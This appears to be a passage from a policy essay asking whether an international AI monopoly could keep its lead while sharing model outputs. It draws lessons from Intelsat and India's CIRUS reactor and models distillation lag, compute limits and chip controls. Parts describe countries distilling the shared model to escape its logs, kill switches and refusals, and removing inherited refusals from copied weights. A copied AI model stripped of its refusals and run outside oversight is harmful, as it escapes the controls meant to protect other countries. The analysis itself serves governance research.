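Meanwhile, satellites faced new competition from fibre-optic cables. AT&T completed the first transoceanic one in 1988, and by 1996 cables carried three times as much of America's overseas telephone traffic as satellites. In 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit. It became a private company in 2001.

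Sharing technical information probably played a small part in weakening Intelsat's monopoly. The Clinton administration's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* notes that the know-how for running a satellite system was "now more widespread", but it puts more weight on cheaper ground stations, the arrival of private operators and fibre-optic cables, which did not depend on Intelsat's satellite data. It treats governments' refusal to let rivals into their markets as the most important remaining barrier to competition.

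Intelsat's contractors also kept the rights to what they invented for it, so rivals could acquire the know-how through ordinary sales. Forethought's plan would largely prevent this, because the international body would own the models and other intellectual property its contractors produced.

Intelsat differs from an AI monopoly in what customers can learn from using the service. A telephone company could route millions of calls through an Intelsat satellite and learn nothing about how to build one, whereas any answer from an AI model could be used to train another. Intelsat's experience is therefore some evidence that a monopoly can survive sharing its methods for a time, but almost no evidence about whether it can survive sharing its outputs.

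Satellites are also hard to hide, because each one needs a rocket launch and an agreed position in orbit. Intelsat's rivals threatened its income more than anyone's safety, so governments could let the monopoly lapse without much risk.

A decade would still be more than enough for Forethought's plan, but members would have to stay committed for that long. Intelsat's most damaging defection was by the United States, which had created it, and the United States would again be the largest shareholder under Forethought's plan.

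### India's reactor and the later conditions on nuclear exports

Atoms for Peace, begun under President Eisenhower in 1953, was the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Arms Control Wonk (2005) points out that the deal predated the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The suppliers therefore relied on India's word.

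India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel rods and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974. It called the explosion peaceful, but Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

The phrase "peaceful purposes" had left room for this defence. The United States tried to rule it out in 1970 by telling India that it would not count explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, according to the declassified State Department cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. By then the promise had been in place in its original wording for 14 years. A treaty that forbids "aggressive action" without specifying whether distillation counts would invite a similar dispute.

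Stricter conditions came slowly. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* quotes Kissinger, then Secretary of State, admitting to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were also "lousy". The United States proposed special restraints on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs.

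The main nuclear exporting countries began meeting as the "London Club", now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, they published their first guidelines in 1978. The guidelines were voluntary, and the National Security Archive says the group at first worked on a "lowest common denominator" basis so that France would take part.

The strongest condition is full-scope safeguards, under which a country accepts inspection of all its nuclear material, not just what it imported. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed this policy in 1995. That was 21 years after India's nuclear test. Suppliers may now also require a customer to get their consent before re-exporting what it bought. They sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only on further conditions, such as an agreement that gives inspectors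 wider powers, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

An international AI body could copy the consent rule fairly easily by forbidding countries to pass on the model's answers without permission. Copying full-scope safeguards would mean inspecting all of a country's AI work, including models it had built without help, and few governments would welcome that.

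Later conditions also couldn't undo earlier deliveries. CIRUS remained India's main source of weapons plutonium until a larger reactor took over in the 1980s. Answers that a country has already collected would be just as hard to recover, so the body would need to set its conditions before the first sale. The nuclear suppliers' pace would be far too slow for AI, where a few months can matter.

Model outputs differ from plutonium in ways that mostly make AI harder to control. India needed a reactor, a way to extract plutonium and 18 years to build a nuclear explosive. A country with a suitable base model could finish a distillation run in weeks on chips that fit in one room. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and notice when some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

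AI is easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because a copied model becomes outdated as the monopoly advances, while plutonium stays useful for a bomb. But a single breach could do more damage with AI, because if one country distilled the shared model and published the weights, anyone could download them. Plutonium can't be copied this way, and Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) still called India the "first and only" country to explode a bomb made from peaceful nuclear imports.

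### The effect of pace

How quickly a copy becomes outdated depends on how often the international body releases new models. Today's leading AI developers stay ahead partly by releasing a new model every few months, which is why Kimi K3 fell so quickly in the rankings.

A monopoly that slows down for safety gives copiers time to catch up. Suppose that copiers take four months to match any model the body shares, which is Epoch AI's more generous estimate of the lag for open-weight models, and that the body pauses development for six months to work on safety. The table shows the body's lead over copiers, in months of progress at the body's normal pace.

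| Sharing policy | Lead before the pause | Lead after the six-month pause | Model that recipients have after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the best model at once | 4 months | None | The body's best |
| Share each model after six months, including during the pause | 10 months | 4 months | The body's best |
| Share each model after six months, but release nothing during the pause | 10 months | 6 months | A year-old model |

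If the body shares its best model at once, copiers catch up in the fourth month of the pause, and the body has no lead for the last two months of safety work. If it holds each model back for six months, its normal lead is ten months, which is that delay plus the copiers' four-month lag. Each extra month of lead gained this way sets recipients back a month.

If the body also stops releases during the pause, copiers match the last shared model after four months and have nothing newer to learn from. The body keeps its six months of unshared progress only as long as copiers can't make that progress themselves.

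The lag may not stay at four months. During a long pause, copiers could collect more answers from the same model, fix weaknesses in their student models and prepare for the next release. But Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it begins well ahead. That would let it pause for longer, provided it didn't share the model that gave it the lead.

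Holding models back is also harder when AI is improving quickly. If progress is slow, a six-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, and recipients lose little. In an intelligence explosion, six months could separate a helpful assistant from a system that can run a laboratory. Recipients would then have the strongest reason to leave the arrangement or cheat just when the body most needed its lead.

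### Catching up with the shared model and passing it

The example assumes that copiers stop when they match the shared model. Distillation becomes less useful as a student approaches its teacher, because the student can already do more of what the teacher's answers show. The student would probably need its own reinforcement learning, a larger base model or new methods to surpass the teacher across a broad range of tasks, and the first two can take a lot of computation.

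Nobody knows exactly how much compute a country would need to pass the shared model. If it took 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, a country would need 20 years with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. With 1,000 chips it would need about four months. MAGIC's limit would forbid the run, while Forethought's would permit one a hundred times larger. Compute limits could therefore stop copiers from passing the shared model even if they didn't stop them from catching up, but only if the limits were much stricter than Forethought's.

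A small training run might be enough for the copied model to surpass its teacher in one skill, such as a kind of programming where answers can be checked automatically and reinforcement learning works well. If the shared model can design and run AI experiments, a country with a copy could also use it to look for cheaper training methods, though the country's chips would still limit how many experiments it could run. The body would be wise to treat the ability to do AI research as a separate reason for holding a model back, even if the model seems harmless in other ways.

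### Whether a stake in the monopoly is enough

Some countries might be able to copy the model but choose not to. A country that shares in the monopoly's success has less reason to compete with it, and Forethought's plan reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing. If every country qualified, one with 50 million people would own about 0.06% of the total equity. On profits of $1 trillion a year, it would receive about $570 million, or $11 per person. Most governments would not want to lose that money, but it wouldn't make up for not having an AI industry.

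Intelsat's members also had a stake in it, but two that had joined at the start, France and West Germany, agreed in 1967 to build their own communications satellites, called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) found that they wanted to strengthen Europe's aerospace industry and to keep Europe from being left with a minor role in Intelsat. They continued even though the planned cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million by 1970 and the first launch had slipped from 1969 to 1973.

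They also hoped that building satellites would win them a larger share of Intelsat's contracts, and the CIA thought this had worked to some degree. Companies outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites and between 28% and 37% of the work on the fourth. A country might similarly start a distillation programme to get better terms from the international body without leaving it.

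Denying countries technology can also create rivals. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says that the United States refused to launch the Symphonie satellites without a "draconian non-compete clause", and that this convinced Europe to develop its own rocket. Ten European countries approved the Ariane programme in July 1973. ArianeGroup makes the rocket and its account probably simplifies the story, but it is a reason not to assume that a less generous monopoly would be safer.

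### Control of chips

The international body might not need to protect its outputs if it controlled the chip supply. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members can buy frontier chips, but non-members aren't guaranteed any, even if they are in good standing. A country with few chips could still distil the shared model, but it would struggle to run the copy for its whole population, and struggle even more to build a more capable model than the original.

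Chip control is probably the best reply to the four-step argument, because it could limit what a copier does next even if copying can't be prevented. However, a few chips may be enough to run a model for an army or an intelligence service, which may be the use that worries other states most. The controls also have to work, and if American officials are right, Moonshot has already got around export rules. Chip control would also make the bargain less attractive, since a country that can't buy chips depends on the body's API for everything.

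### The benefits and dangers of spread

Some spread of capability might be desirable. A country with its own model would have some protection if the monopoly's leading members withheld service to win a political argument. Forethought says it could be important to share some AI technologies so that power doesn't become too concentrated, while restricting a small class that favours attackers over defenders. It doesn't explain how the international body would do both.

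It would also be less exposed to other countries' wars. According to Stauffacher, attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

A near-equivalent model outside all oversight would undermine many of the safeguards that justified the monopoly. The international body can keep logs, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw faulty models. Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches for the project's data centres. None of these controls would affect a copy running on another country's chips, and its owner could remove any refusals it had inherited.

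The copy would also put pressure on the body. If the body might soon be overtaken by a less careful developer, it would have to choose between cutting its safety work short and losing its lead.

Whether the spread of copied models does more good than harm depends on what they can do. A copied model for translation, teaching or office work would make a country less dependent at little risk to others. One that can break into other countries' networks would be far more dangerous, and it would be a poor defence against concentrated power if its owner were a dictatorship. The body could therefore share ordinary abilities freely and withhold dangerous ones, although many skills, such as programming, are both.

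### Four ways to share

The main choices differ in how much they give recipients and how much they risk.

| What the body shares | Benefit to recipients | Risk to exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Medicines, materials and scientific findings, but no say in which questions the model answers | Very low |
| Restricted API access | Much everyday work, with limits on volume, subjects or the age of the model | Low for old models, moderate for new ones |
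| Wide API access to the best model | Nearly everything the model can do, for as long as the supplier provides it | High if recipients have strong base models and some chips |
| Shared weights | Full use on the recipient's own machines, with no supplier to cut it off | Total for that model, and outsiders gain a new base model |

Sharing only results protects exclusivity best, but it may not persuade enough countries to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, and Stauffacher says many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers delivered too little. He wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early". A monopoly that offered cures it had not yet discovered would start with less credibility than one that offered a working service. A share of the profits would help, but it might also take years to arrive.

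Restricted access to older models is the most promising compromise for a plan that needs a lead of a few months or years. It works less well if the body has to share its newest model to keep powerful countries in the arrangement, or if progress is so fast that older models are worth little.

Wide access to the best model makes sense only if the body trusts some other protection, most likely control of chips. Otherwise, it would lose its lead during any long pause.

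Sharing weights is especially damaging to a plan like MAGIC, whose compute limit is meant to leave outsiders with old base models. A country that received the body's weights would not need to train a base model or distil anything, and could spend all its chips on improving the model it received. The body would lose much less by releasing a model no stronger than the open-weight models outsiders already had. It would first need to test that model with the refusals removed, because recipients could remove them within days and the body could never take the weights back.
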